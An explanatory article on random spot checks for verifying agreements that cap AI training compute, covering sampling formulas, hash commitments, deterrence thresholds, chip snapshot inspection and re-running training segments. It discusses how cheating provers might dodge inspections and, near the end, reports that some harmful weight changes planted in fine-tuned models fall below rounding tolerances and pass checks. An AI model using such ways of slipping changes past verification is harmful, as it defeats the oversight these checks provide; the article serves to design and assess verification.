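# Random spot checks meant to deter cheating on AI training compute agreements

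## Why checking a sample can be enough

Random spot checks are a proposed method of verifying agreements on the training of AI models. Inspectors would examine only a random sample of a country's or company's AI chips, training work or computing records. This can be enough to deter cheating because a party that badly wants to avoid exposure may decide not to cheat even when the chance of being caught is modest. Tax audits and ticket inspections on trains deter cheating in the same way.

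The agreements concern training compute, the total amount of calculation used to produce a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Based on figures in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, which would take a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, about ten years. Compute is convenient to regulate because it roughly tracks what a model can do, and because the largest training runs use large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, which is hard to hide.

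States might cap large training runs, require approval for them, or only require each other to declare them. According to Shavit, they would do so because rivals in a race feel pressure to skimp on testing. Each might prefer to be more careful if the others were too, but none can see whether the others are. For this reason, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect verification to widen what the US and China could agree on. Politics is a separate difficulty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China would refuse any deal on the pace of AI that left it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

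The prover is the party that owns the chips and must show that it follows the rules. The verifier is the party that checks. A company can be the prover and its own government the verifier. In an agreement between states, the prover may be a government that answers for every firm on its territory, and the verifier may be a rival government or an international agency.

A data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from the outside as one training a permitted model, since only the code and data differ. The verifier therefore has to find out what the chips computed, but it cannot check everything, because repeating a whole training run takes as much compute as the original. Ignoring small sites would not reduce the work much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that even centres with a few hundred chips may need monitoring, because better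 algorithms get more out of fewer chips and developers can increasingly spread one run over several sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several things a verifier could sample. Devices on a data centre's network could log a random part of the traffic between chips or servers, which might reveal work the prover never declared. The verifier could re-run random segments of a training run to check whether the results roughly match those claimed. Inspectors could also trace the location and owner of randomly picked chips, from the factory to their destruction, to check whether anyone is assembling a secret data centre.

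### Committing before the draw

Sampling works only if the prover cannot tell in time which items the verifier will pick. Suppose a training run's record has 10,000 segments, 100 of them falsified. If the prover learns before handing anything over that the verifier wants segments 12, 407 and 6,350, it needs to fix only those three. Similarly, Avenhaus (2004) reports in *Applications of Inspection Games* that habitual fare dodgers in Munich often recognise ticket inspectors before the inspectors reach them.

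One remedy is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the string to a fingerprint of the file. Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to a file that produces it, or find two different files with the same hash. A party that hands over the hash of a record has therefore tied itself to that record without showing it, which is called a commitment. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* mentions that commitments are also used in auctions and negotiations, where each side fears that a rival will narrowly outbid it if it shows its offer first.

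In a training agreement, the prover would record its work, hash each record and give the verifier the hashes before the verifier draws its sample. The prover would then produce the sampled records, and the verifier would hash them again and compare the results with the original hashes. An altered record would give a different hash. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, a prover that cannot produce the matching record fails the check, even if the record was lost.

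A commitment fixes a record even if the record is false, so the verifier still needs a way to detect false records. One way is re-execution, which means running the recorded computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result. Hashes cover only what somebody recorded. Work on chips the verifier doesn't know about leaves no hash, so inspectors would have to find those chips some other way.

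### How many checks it takes

Let q be the violating share, the fraction of chips, segments or records that would reveal a violation if the verifier checked them. One random check misses the violation with probability 1 − q. If the verifier makes n checks, each independent of the others, all of them miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The detection probability d, the chance that at least one check hits, is then

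d = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With 100 bad segments among 10,000, q is 1%. Ten checks give a detection probability a little under 10%, and a hundred give 63%.

The formula assumes the verifier might pick the same item twice. A verifier that never repeats an item is slightly more likely to detect cheating. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, derives the bounds for that case as part of designing spot checks on companies that store other people's files. In its example, a server has corrupted 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, and checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption with a probability above 99%.

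The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of bad blocks but hardly at all on the size of the file. The same 460 checks would be enough for ten million blocks if the server had spoiled 1% of them, which makes sampling attractive for very large computations. If only one block in 10,000 is bad, 460 checks find it less than 5% of the time, and Ateniese and colleagues concede that plain spot checks are no use against damage that small. This is serious for stored files, because one changed bit can ruin an encrypted one. It is less serious for training runs, because only big runs would be worth forbidding, and a big run fills many segments and occupies many chips. The prover will still keep q as low as it can, so the safe value to use in the formula is the smallest share at which the violation is still worth committing.

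### The covert adversary

How high d should be depends on who might cheat. Cryptographers who design joint computations on private data had traditionally planned for two kinds of party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but learns what it can from the messages it sees, and a malicious party may do anything at all. Protection against malicious parties is stronger but takes more computation and communication. In 2007 Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed an intermediate case, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it expects not to be caught. They thought this described many parties in business, politics and diplomacy, where a party exposed as a cheat would lose its reputation.

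The deterrence factor is the minimum probability that the protocol detects an attempt to cheat. In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens one at random to inspect it and uses the remaining copy. A party that rigs one copy has an even chance of being caught, so the deterrence factor is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of them opened, it rises to 9/10.

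The guarantee does not rule out successful cheating, and a party that cheats without being caught gets everything it was after. Aumann and Lindell accept that some parties will weigh the risk against the benefit and decide to cheat, so they let users adjust the deterrence factor to the circumstances. They do not specify how high it should be.

Shavit and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* both treat the prover as a covert adversary in this sense. The system overview concludes that the verifier can combine imperfect checks, because a covert adversary fails if it is caught even once, whereas an open attacker can keep trying. Two independent checks that each catch 10% of violations catch 19% together.

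### When cheating stops paying

In the economic model of deterrence, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the probability of suffering it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, after a long gap, to Gary Becker in 1968. Let G be the prover's gain from an undetected violation, relative to complying, and L the loss that detection brings. The payoff from complying is set to zero.

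Suppose that detection also wipes out the gain, for example because the verifier catches the run halfway and the prover has to abandon it. With probability 1 − d the prover gains G, and with probability d it loses L. On average, cheating brings

(1 − d)G − dL

which is negative when d exceeds G/(G + L). This is the deterrence threshold. Avenhaus arrives at an equivalent condition for arms-control treaties, using a game between an inspector and an inspected state. Officials and political scientists have often complained that such models assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. His reply is that nobody can show compliance to be the state's best choice without working out what happens when it does not comply.

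Ticket inspection works the same way. If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, dodging costs more on average than buying a ticket once inspectors check more than one passenger in twenty.

The calculation changes if a cheater keeps its gain after being caught. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in the journal version of *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, remark that bank robbery would be harder to deter if robbers could keep the money after their arrest. Shavit notes that once a forbidden training run has finished, its owner can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without anyone noticing. The cheater then has G for certain and loses L with probability d, so cheating is deterred only when dL exceeds G. Since d cannot exceed 1, even certain detection fails to deter when L is below G. Here the speed of the checks may matter more than their number, because a check that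 stops the run before it finishes denies the cheater the gain.

The table sets G at 1 and the violating share at 1%, and gives the smallest number of checks that takes d past the threshold.

| Loss L | Threshold, gain forfeited | Checks | Threshold, gain kept | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 11 | 11.1% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 29 | 33.3% | 41 |
| 1 | 50% | 69 | out of reach | none suffices |
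| 0.5 | 66.7% | 110 | out of reach | none suffices |

Whether a cheater who is caught gets to keep the model hardly changes the chance of detection needed to deter cheating when the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, but it changes it a lot when the loss and gain are equal.

The same arithmetic leads to Becker's best-known conclusion, that an authority can spend less on policing by raising the fine, since fewer checks with a heavier penalty deter just as well. Low sampling rates for AI training rely on this tradeoff, so they work only if L is large enough. The formulas also assume that the prover cares only about its average payoff. A risk-averse prover needs less checking, while a government that believes it is losing the race anyway may be willing to gamble. Deterrence also requires the prover to know roughly what d is and to believe that the penalty will follow.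 False alarms, which flag a compliant party, weaken deterrence further.

### Deterring a violation and catching one

If a violator gains G = 1 by cheating, but forfeits that gain and loses a further L = 9 when caught, deterrence requires a detection probability above 10%. When 1% of the items are in violation, 11 random checks give a probability of 10.5%. A verifier might instead ignore G and L and set a confidence target, such as a 95% chance of catching the violation, which takes 299 checks. If the violating share falls to 0.1%, deterrence takes 106 checks and the 95% target takes 2,995. In both cases, the confidence target requires nearly thirty times as many checks as deterrence.

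Even when 11 checks are enough to deter cheating, they would miss a violation almost nine times in ten. If the prover cheats anyway, because it is reckless or because the verifier overestimated L, the verifier will probably never find out. Eleven clean checks are therefore weak evidence of compliance. Someone who initially thought cheating was as likely as not should still put the probability at 47% after 11 clean checks, compared with about 5% after 299. The prospect of inspection can deter the prover before any checks take place, but a small number of clean checks gives the verifier little evidence to show a suspicious legislature at home.

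A high confidence target also does not guarantee deterrence. If cheaters forfeit their gain when caught, a 95% chance of detection deters anyone whose loss would exceed about a nineteenth of the gain, which should be nearly everyone. If they keep the gain, that chance deters them only if the loss is at least slightly larger than the gain. A government that expected a decisive lead from a forbidden model and only mild sanctions afterwards would go ahead even if it knew inspectors would catch it.

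## Inspecting a random sample of chips

Shavit introduced spot checks to AI governance in 2023 by asking how many chips an inspector would have to examine to be fairly sure of finding one that had been used in a forbidden training run. Under the proposed scheme, every AI chip keeps a sparse record of what it has been training, and a directory lists each chip's owner. Inspectors examine a few chips at random, reading their records and checking for signs of tampering.

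### What the chip records

A large model's weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards, and each chip holds and updates its own shard. Shavit wants the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, to copy the shard at random moments. The firmware would briefly freeze the chip, send the copy to storage on the prover's side and compute a hash of it. The hash would stay in a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can write to, or go to a server the verifier trusts. The logged copy, or its hash, is called a weight snapshot. The timing has to be random because a prover that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each copy.

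One shard is enough to identify a run, because it consists of millions or billions of numbers that a different run has practically no chance of reproducing. But an inspector cannot tell from a shard whether the run was legal, or even whether it was large. The prover therefore has to keep a training transcript for every run, including small ones, with the data order, settings and intermediate weights needed to repeat the run.

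Freezing one chip can hold up all the others in the run, so Shavit proposes taking only one snapshot per chip every ten days on average.

A prover might install firmware that logs nothing. To prevent this, chips would run only firmware cryptographically signed by the manufacturer, and manufacturers would sign only versions that log. Nvidia once enforced limits on cryptocurrency mining in a similar way. Chips would also have to block older versions signed before logging was introduced.

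### The directory and the inspection

The verifier can only draw a fair sample if it knows which chips exist. Shavit thinks a group of governments could count them at the plants that make them, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips (14 nanometres or below). Cameras could monitor the key machines. If chips or unfinished wafers went missing on the way to a customer, whoever last held them would be held responsible. A directory would then match each chip's serial number to an owner, and owners would report resales and breakages.

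Shavit insists on physical inspection, although the chips could in principle send their logs over a network, because a government that has a chip and plenty of time can defeat the chip's protections. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. An inspector would first check that the chip's serial number matches the one drawn, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector would then read the snapshot hashes and look for tampering. A prover that did not want foreign inspectors inside its data centres could remove the storage drives and ship the servers to a neutral site. Shavit cites as a precedent the START arms treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random.

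### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips to inspect in each round. The example values below come from a row of Shavit's table for Chinchilla-280B, a projected larger version of DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | size of the run to be caught, in FLOPs | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | FLOPs one chip performs per day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100) |
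| T | length of the run, in days | 30 |
| T_m | days between rounds of inspection | 30 |
| C | chips the prover owns | 10^7 |
| f | snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| s | chips to inspect per round | to be found |

To finish in T days, the run needs at least H/(aT) chips, which is a fraction H/(aTC) of all the chips the prover owns. This minimum assumes that every chip runs at full capacity. Real runs fall short of that, so they need more chips and are easier to find.

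A chip from the run is only incriminating if it logged a snapshot at the time. Shavit treats snapshots as a Poisson process, which means that they come at random moments but at a constant average rate. A chip then goes T_m days without one with probability e^(−fT_m). So one random inspection finds evidence with probability

q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT_m))

which is the violating share. A run of T days passes through T/T_m rounds of s inspections each, and all of them miss with probability (1 − q)^(sT/T_m). The verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives Equation 1:

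s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × T_m/T

This is the ordinary sampling formula, d = 1 − (1 − q)^n, with sT/T_m in place of n. (Anyone following the derivation in Shavit's appendix should know that one line has a misprint. If p_n is the chance that a whole round finds nothing, the detection probability is 1 minus p_n raised to the number of rounds, whereas the appendix has 1 − p_n raised to that number.)

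In the example, H/a is about 114,600 chip-days, so a 30-day run needs about 3,820 chips, or 0.038% of the ten million. If chips log one snapshot every ten days, about 95% of the 3,820 will have logged at least one within the month, which lowers q to 0.0363%. Then log(0.1) / log(1 − q) is about 6,340, which is the number of chips to inspect each month because T and T_m are equal. This adds up to about 77,000 chips a year, or less than 1% of the total.

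More frequent snapshots would reduce the number of inspections by at most 5%, even if every chip in the run were certain to hold one. But with only one snapshot every hundred days, the verifier would need about 283,000 inspections a year.

### What the 90% covers

If a rule caps training compute at H, a snapshot from before the run passes H doesn't show a violation, because the prover could have legally stopped there. A run that goes only slightly over the cap leaves very few snapshots from after that point. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach 2H, which leave many such snapshots. With a cap of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOPs, the 77,000 inspections give a 90% chance of catching runs of twice that size. To catch runs of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOPs, the verifier would have to set the cap at half that and inspect twice as many chips. Shavit doubts that smaller overruns matter much, because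 models improve slowly as compute grows. Catching a run only 10% over the cap could take ten times as many inspections.

The 90% is also the chance of finding evidence within 30 days of the end of the run. The hashes stay on the chips, so another month of inspections has the same 90% chance, which brings the total to 99%. But by then the prover has had weeks to copy the finished model. Shavit suggests that a verifier who wants to step in earlier should aim at a fraction of H and inspect on a rolling basis. Aiming at a tenth of H takes about ten times as many inspections.

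Shavit gives no reason for choosing 90%. A covert adversary's decision to cheat should depend on G and L, but the calculation uses neither, so p is a confidence target rather than a deterrence threshold. The number of inspections depends heavily on the choice of p. In the example, a 10% chance of detection requires about 3,500 inspections a year, a 50% chance 23,000, and a 99% chance 154,000.

### Trying to dodge the sample

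A prover might train on fewer chips for longer, hoping that a small group would escape notice. If it uses half as many chips, each inspection is half as likely to hit one, but the run lasts twice as long and passes through twice as many rounds. Shavit writes the detection probability for a run stretched k-fold as

1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks)

where b is the share of the prover's chips that the original run would have used. In the example above, stretching the run lowers the detection probability from 90% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, however large k is. The trick works slightly better for a run that would have taken up a fifth of all the prover's chips, but even a hundredfold stretch only brings the probability down to about 87%. A 30-day run would then take more than eight years.

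A prover who instead uses many chips for a short time each, so that most never log a snapshot, is easier to catch. The total number of snapshots depends on the total chip-days, which stay the same, so spreading the work out leaves snapshots on more chips. Suppose the prover in the example trains on 38,200 chips for three days instead of 3,820 chips for thirty. Only about a quarter of the chips will log a snapshot, but that is still about 9,900 incriminating chips instead of 3,600. The same 6,340 inspections would then have a more than 99% chance of catching the run. Shavit proves the general result, assuming that inspectors arrive after the run has ended.

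Collusion between firms is more of a threat. Suppose ten firms own 100,000 chips each. If one firm did the whole Chinchilla-280B training run, about 63 inspections a month at that firm would have a 90% chance of detecting it. If all ten firms contribute a tenth of the chips and the verifier audits only one firm, the same 63 inspections would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the run. Shavit is most worried about governments, which could force several of their own firms to take part.

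The remedy is to inspect every owner in the background and treat them all as a single prover. In the example, 63 inspections a month at each of the ten firms bring the probability back to about 90%. The probability depends on the fraction of chips inspected across the whole pool, so collusion mainly defeats a verifier that audits only the owners it picks. Auditing every owner looks manageable because ownership is concentrated. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

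However, chip owners do not always do the training themselves. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI rents its computing capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A directory of owners would list those chips under the providers' names, and one customer could spread a training run across several providers without any of them conspiring.

### Inspecting the whole world

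For worldwide coverage, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and again a run the size of Chinchilla-280B. Faster chips make a run easier to hide because fewer are needed. A 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days would require about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, particularly if owners brought them to a central site, so about 232 inspectors would be needed. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

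The comparison is encouraging, but it depends on that figure of 1,000, or four to five chips per working day, which is assumed rather than measured. It also leaves out the people and computers needed to check the transcripts.

The figure of ten million chips was a 2023 guess about the future, and was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. The five largest chip designers had already shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The table below repeats Shavit's calculation with C at 20 million, treating the average chip as equal to an H100 and keeping every other setting the same.

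The run sizes come from several sources. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, and in a separate list estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic recently disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26. For a small run, the table uses the open model in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), which has 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training data. The usual rule of thumb, six times active parameters times tokens, gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs.

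| Run | FLOPs | H100s needed for 30 days | Inspections a year | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 120 | 4.9 million | 24% |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10^24 | 960 | 615,000 | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8,100 | 73,000 | 0.4% |
| Most 2026 Claude models (upper limit) | 10^26 | 38,600 | 15,300 | 0.08% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 193,000 | 3,000 | 0.015% |

If each inspector checked 1,000 chips, three inspectors could check for training runs the size of Grok 4's worldwide, while checking for runs the size of GPT-3's would take nearly 5,000 inspectors. The number of inspections needed is almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the run.

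These figures are already somewhat low. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the inspections needed for a run of fixed size grow at the same rate. If capacity kept growing at that pace through 2026, catching a run of 10^25 FLOPs anywhere in the world now takes about 400,000 inspections a year and 400 inspectors, well above the IAEA's number. Shavit's value for *a* also assumes 16-bit numbers, but major labs now train with 8-bit numbers too, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, which halves the number of chips a cheater needs and doubles the number of inspections required.

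The stock also includes both fast and slow chips, and a cheater would choose the fast ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 chips for Google's TPU line, with the combined computing power of two million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. A training run on such chips needs fewer of them, so a verifier that sampled all chips equally would miss it more often than the table suggests. The verifier should therefore sample the fastest chips more heavily.

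Auditing a single developer takes far less work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Finding a run of 10^26 FLOPs among them would take about 106 inspections a month.

### Which runs are worth catching

The scheme's practicality therefore depends on how large a dangerous run has to be. Shavit expected the most concerning runs to be near the frontier, and those would stay easy to catch. On one reading, the trend supports this, because Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the world's computing capacity. If both trends continue, the number of inspections needed to catch a frontier run will roughly halve each year.

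But the most capable models don't necessarily come from the largest training runs. backslashN saw Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since it suggests that small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, which may well have used more compute. Even so, 10^26 FLOPs is a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and some of the models below that limit advanced the state of the art.

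More efficient training makes this worse, as Shavit foresaw. According to *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. That is around half of what GPT-3 took, or about sixty H100s running for a month. To catch a run that small, inspectors would have to make nearly ten million inspections a year, a number equal to about half of all the AI chips in the world. A small staff can use spot checks to enforce a cap on very large runs, but not a cap set as low as the compute now needed to match today's open models.

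### Chips that nobody samples

All these figures assume that every chip is in the directory. If a run uses only unlisted chips, its violating share is zero and no number of inspections will find it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Even the low estimate would be enough to train a model larger than Grok 4 in a month, if someone could link the chips and keep them fully busy. No one has a complete list of chips to start from. Epoch AI's sales estimates mostly have error ranges spanning a factor of two, and they do not subtract chips that owners have retired. Falsely reporting chips as scrapped would be a good way to hide them, and Shavit wants an investigation whenever one owner reports losing a large number.

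Chips sold before the scheme begins are another gap, which Curtis and Wyckoff list among its weaknesses. Governments may not be able to find these chips, and many may lack the necessary security features. Shavit expected them to matter less as newer chips overtook them. With capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips that exist on the day an agreement starts would make up only about 15% of the world's capacity two years later, but that would still be enough for many large training runs.

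Shavit also accepts that some chips would have to be exempt. Scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from AI training. Small research groups might also find the logging too burdensome. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the prover agrees to have monitored. Exempting 1% of 20 million chips would leave 200,000 unmonitored, about as many as a 30-day training run of Grok 4's size needs. As one safeguard, Shavit mentions limiting how exempt chips can connect to each other, so that nobody could use them together for a large run, but leaves open how inspectors would confirm this afterwards.

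### When an inspection fails

Inspectors may examine a tampered chip and still miss the tampering. If tampering shows up only half the time, and each failure is independent of the others, the share of chips with detectable tampering halves, and the verifier can compensate by inspecting twice as many chips. More inspections do not help if the same failure affects every chip. A government that could disable logging without leaving marks could do so on every chip in the run, and inspectors would find nothing. The same applies if the chipmaker colludes with the prover and hides a back door in the firmware, or if someone alters the chips during manufacture. Shavit recommends open designs for the security components, so that suspicious governments can examine them, but considers a full defence against such attacks beyond the paper's scope.

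Logging is also difficult because different training programs keep the weights in different parts of memory, and the firmware has to copy the right part. Shavit suggests saving the program with the snapshot so that the verifier can later work out where the weights were. Even a perfect snapshot proves a violation only if the verifier can establish which run produced it. The verifier relies on a transcript supplied by the prover to do this, and Shavit left the problem of detecting false transcripts securely and efficiently open.

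## Re-running random segments of a training run

A prover whose chips hold snapshots of a forbidden model needs a false transcript that makes the weights appear to come from a permitted run. The verifier can test a transcript without repeating the whole run by re-running a few short, randomly chosen segments and checking whether the results match what the prover recorded.

### How a segment check works

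In each small step of training, the training program takes a batch of data and changes the weights to improve the model's output on that batch. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the prover saves all the weights every 100 steps. These saved copies, called checkpoints, divide the run into 1,000 segments. For each segment, the prover also keeps the data in its original order, the settings, and the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that sets the size of each change. The prover gives the verifier hashes of these records as a commitment.

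The verifier then draws, say, ten segments. It loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, feeds in the recorded data, repeats the 100 steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small rounding differences between chips build up and may keep the two from matching exactly, so the verifier accepts any gap below a certain tolerance. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during the segment. An honest segment scores close to 0. If the prover skipped the training and recorded the same checkpoint at both ends, the score is 1.

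Re-running ten segments out of 1,000 takes 1% of the original computing. For a run of 10^26 FLOPs, that is still about three times as much as training GPT-3 took. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments would reduce the computing for ten checks to 0.1% of the original, but the prover would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, and Shavit notes that each one may take up terabytes.

No government would hand its best model to a rival for checking, so Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The prover first gives the verifier only hashes of its training records. It later loads the records into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports only whether they passed.

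### Proof-of-Learning

The method comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed it to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The idea was that only the real owner would have a history of checkpoints leading to the final weights. Forging that history from the finished model alone should take a thief at least as much computing as the owner used for training.

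Their verifier first checks the starting weights, which must either look random or come from an earlier model with its own proof. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have started from lucky random weights. For each pass through the data, the verifier then re-runs only the few segments in which the weights moved furthest. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training usually moves the weights a little at a time, so the largest movements are the most likely to reveal a forger who skipped work. They left the number of segments per pass for the verifier to calibrate or the law to fix, rather than deriving it from a target probability of catching a forger.

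Other researchers later forged records that passed this check using less computing than honest training. Such a rule depends only on the record, so a forger who knows the rule can work out which segments the verifier will re-run. If the verifier instead picks segments at random after the prover has committed to the record, any falsified segment might be re-run.

The draw also has to stay secret until the whole run is over, which makes storage harder. Nguyen and colleagues cut storage 5- to 17-fold by having the prover commit after each pass through the data, learn which of that pass's segments the verifier has drawn, and delete the rest. But if the prover knows that the verifier will draw only ten segments, it can safely fake the rest of the run once the tenth is revealed. They suggest drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the prover can't predict future draws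 from past ones.

### When the prover knows the true history

A treaty violator is harder to catch than a model thief. It carried out the forbidden run itself, so it has a genuine history to work from, and it may be willing to spend more computing on a forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit therefore defined a stricter standard, Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A checking procedure meets it if

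- it accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small;
- it takes no more than a computing time J;
- no method that takes less than a computing time F can produce a false transcript that passes with probability above 1 − δ₂.

δ₂ is the minimum chance of catching any false transcript that takes less than F to make. Shavit gives it no value, but it matters as much as the 90% chance of finding an incriminating chip, because the verifier must both find the chip and expose the false transcript. If re-running exposes a false transcript 65% of the time, the overall chance of catching the violation falls from 90% to about 59%. F matters too, because the resources spent on a forgery reduce the cheater's gain G.

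In 2023 no known procedure met the standard, but Shavit suggested several ways to make forgery harder. The prover could be required to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, which would stop it from passing off one long run as several short ones. It could also commit to its data and settings before training, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will log. Committing to data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, where a model may generate its own training data during training. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger never knows all the tests a transcript must pass.

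*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces two such tests. One lets the prover commit to the random seed used in training in a way the verifier can check. The other relies on the fact that a model temporarily overfits to data it has just seen, doing unusually well on those examples. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data that the transcript lists just before it, the transcript is probably false. In the paper's experiments, the tests caught every attack then known from research on Proof-of-Learning.

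### Ten checks among a thousand blocks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies spot checks to cloud fine-tuning, in which a customer pays a provider to train an existing model further on the customer's data. Its system, AFTUNE, divides the work by layers as well as by steps, so that each block is small enough to re-run inside a protected area of an ordinary processor. The provider commits to the values at the edges of each block, and the customer later picks the blocks to re-run.

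In their example, a cheating provider has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks, and a customer who checks 1% of the blocks, or ten, has about a 65% chance of catching it. That chance falls to about 10% if the provider altered only ten blocks, and to 1% if it altered one. Jin and colleagues therefore expect a cheater to confine its changes to as few blocks as possible.

They do not derive the 1% from the provider's gain or loss. They argue that a single detection permanently destroys trust, which would make the loss large, but they do not quantify it. The gain matters indirectly, because they suggest that a customer choose a sampling rate by estimating how much of the model a provider would have to replace with something cheaper before cheating became worthwhile. This estimate gives the smallest number of altered blocks the customer needs to worry about, and nobody has to put a monetary value on the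 fraud.

### When a check misses

These figures assume that re-running an altered segment always exposes it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three types of small neural network, with at most 500,000 parameters each. They faked the last part of each run by recording the same checkpoint repeatedly, then re-ran ten segments of 50 steps each. The formula predicts that a run with 10% of its segments faked will escape detection at most 35% of the time. The measured rate was 31% to 49%, depending on the network. With 30% faked, runs escaped detection 2–4% of the time, against a predicted 3%.

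The 49% was mostly due to chance. Of the 22 fake runs that escaped detection, 21 did so because none of the ten randomly drawn segments was faked. In the other run, one drawn segment was partly faked, but the prover had trained honestly for the first 35 of the segment's 50 steps. The segment scored 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65, so it passed.

The tolerance was this loose because image-recognition networks use operations whose results do not repeat exactly on graphics chips. Nguyen and colleagues set it at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest training, which put it between 0.05 and 0.84 for these networks. Even so, the checks wrongly rejected 3% of the honest runs. A tighter tolerance or additional checks would catch more cheating but raise more false alarms. If false alarms occurred independently in each segment, going from ten checks to 29 would raise the share of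 honest runs rejected from 3% to about 8%.

If each check catches an altered block only half the time, the chance of detection in the AFTUNE example falls from 65% to about 40%. The table shows how this changes the smallest loss L, as a multiple of G, that would deter the cheater if it also loses the gain when caught.

| Altered blocks (of 1,000) | Chance that ten checks detect it | Loss needed to deter | Chance if each check misses half | Loss needed to deter |
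|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 0.5 × G | 40% | 1.5 × G |
| 10 | 10% | 9 × G | 5% | 19 × G |
| 1 | 1% | 99 × G | 0.5% | 199 × G |

As with tampered chips, doubling the number of checks makes up for random misses, but a cheater who keeps every change below the tolerance will pass no matter how many are run.

Whether such small changes help a cheater depends on the task. Jin and colleagues tried to plant hidden behaviour in models by changing the weights during training, and found that this required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. Checks on a model's answers were less safe because, with 16-bit numbers, some harmful changes were no larger than the rounding errors, so they recommend at least 32-bit numbers for those checks. Bit-exact replay, which requires the re-run to match exactly, would remove the tolerance.

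### Rules on compute and rules on data

How well sampling works therefore depends on what the agreement forbids. A prover that breaks a limit on total compute has to account for a lot of chip time. If it hides the run by reporting invented work, the false records fill many segments. When a tenth of the segments are false, 29 random checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one, however long the record is.

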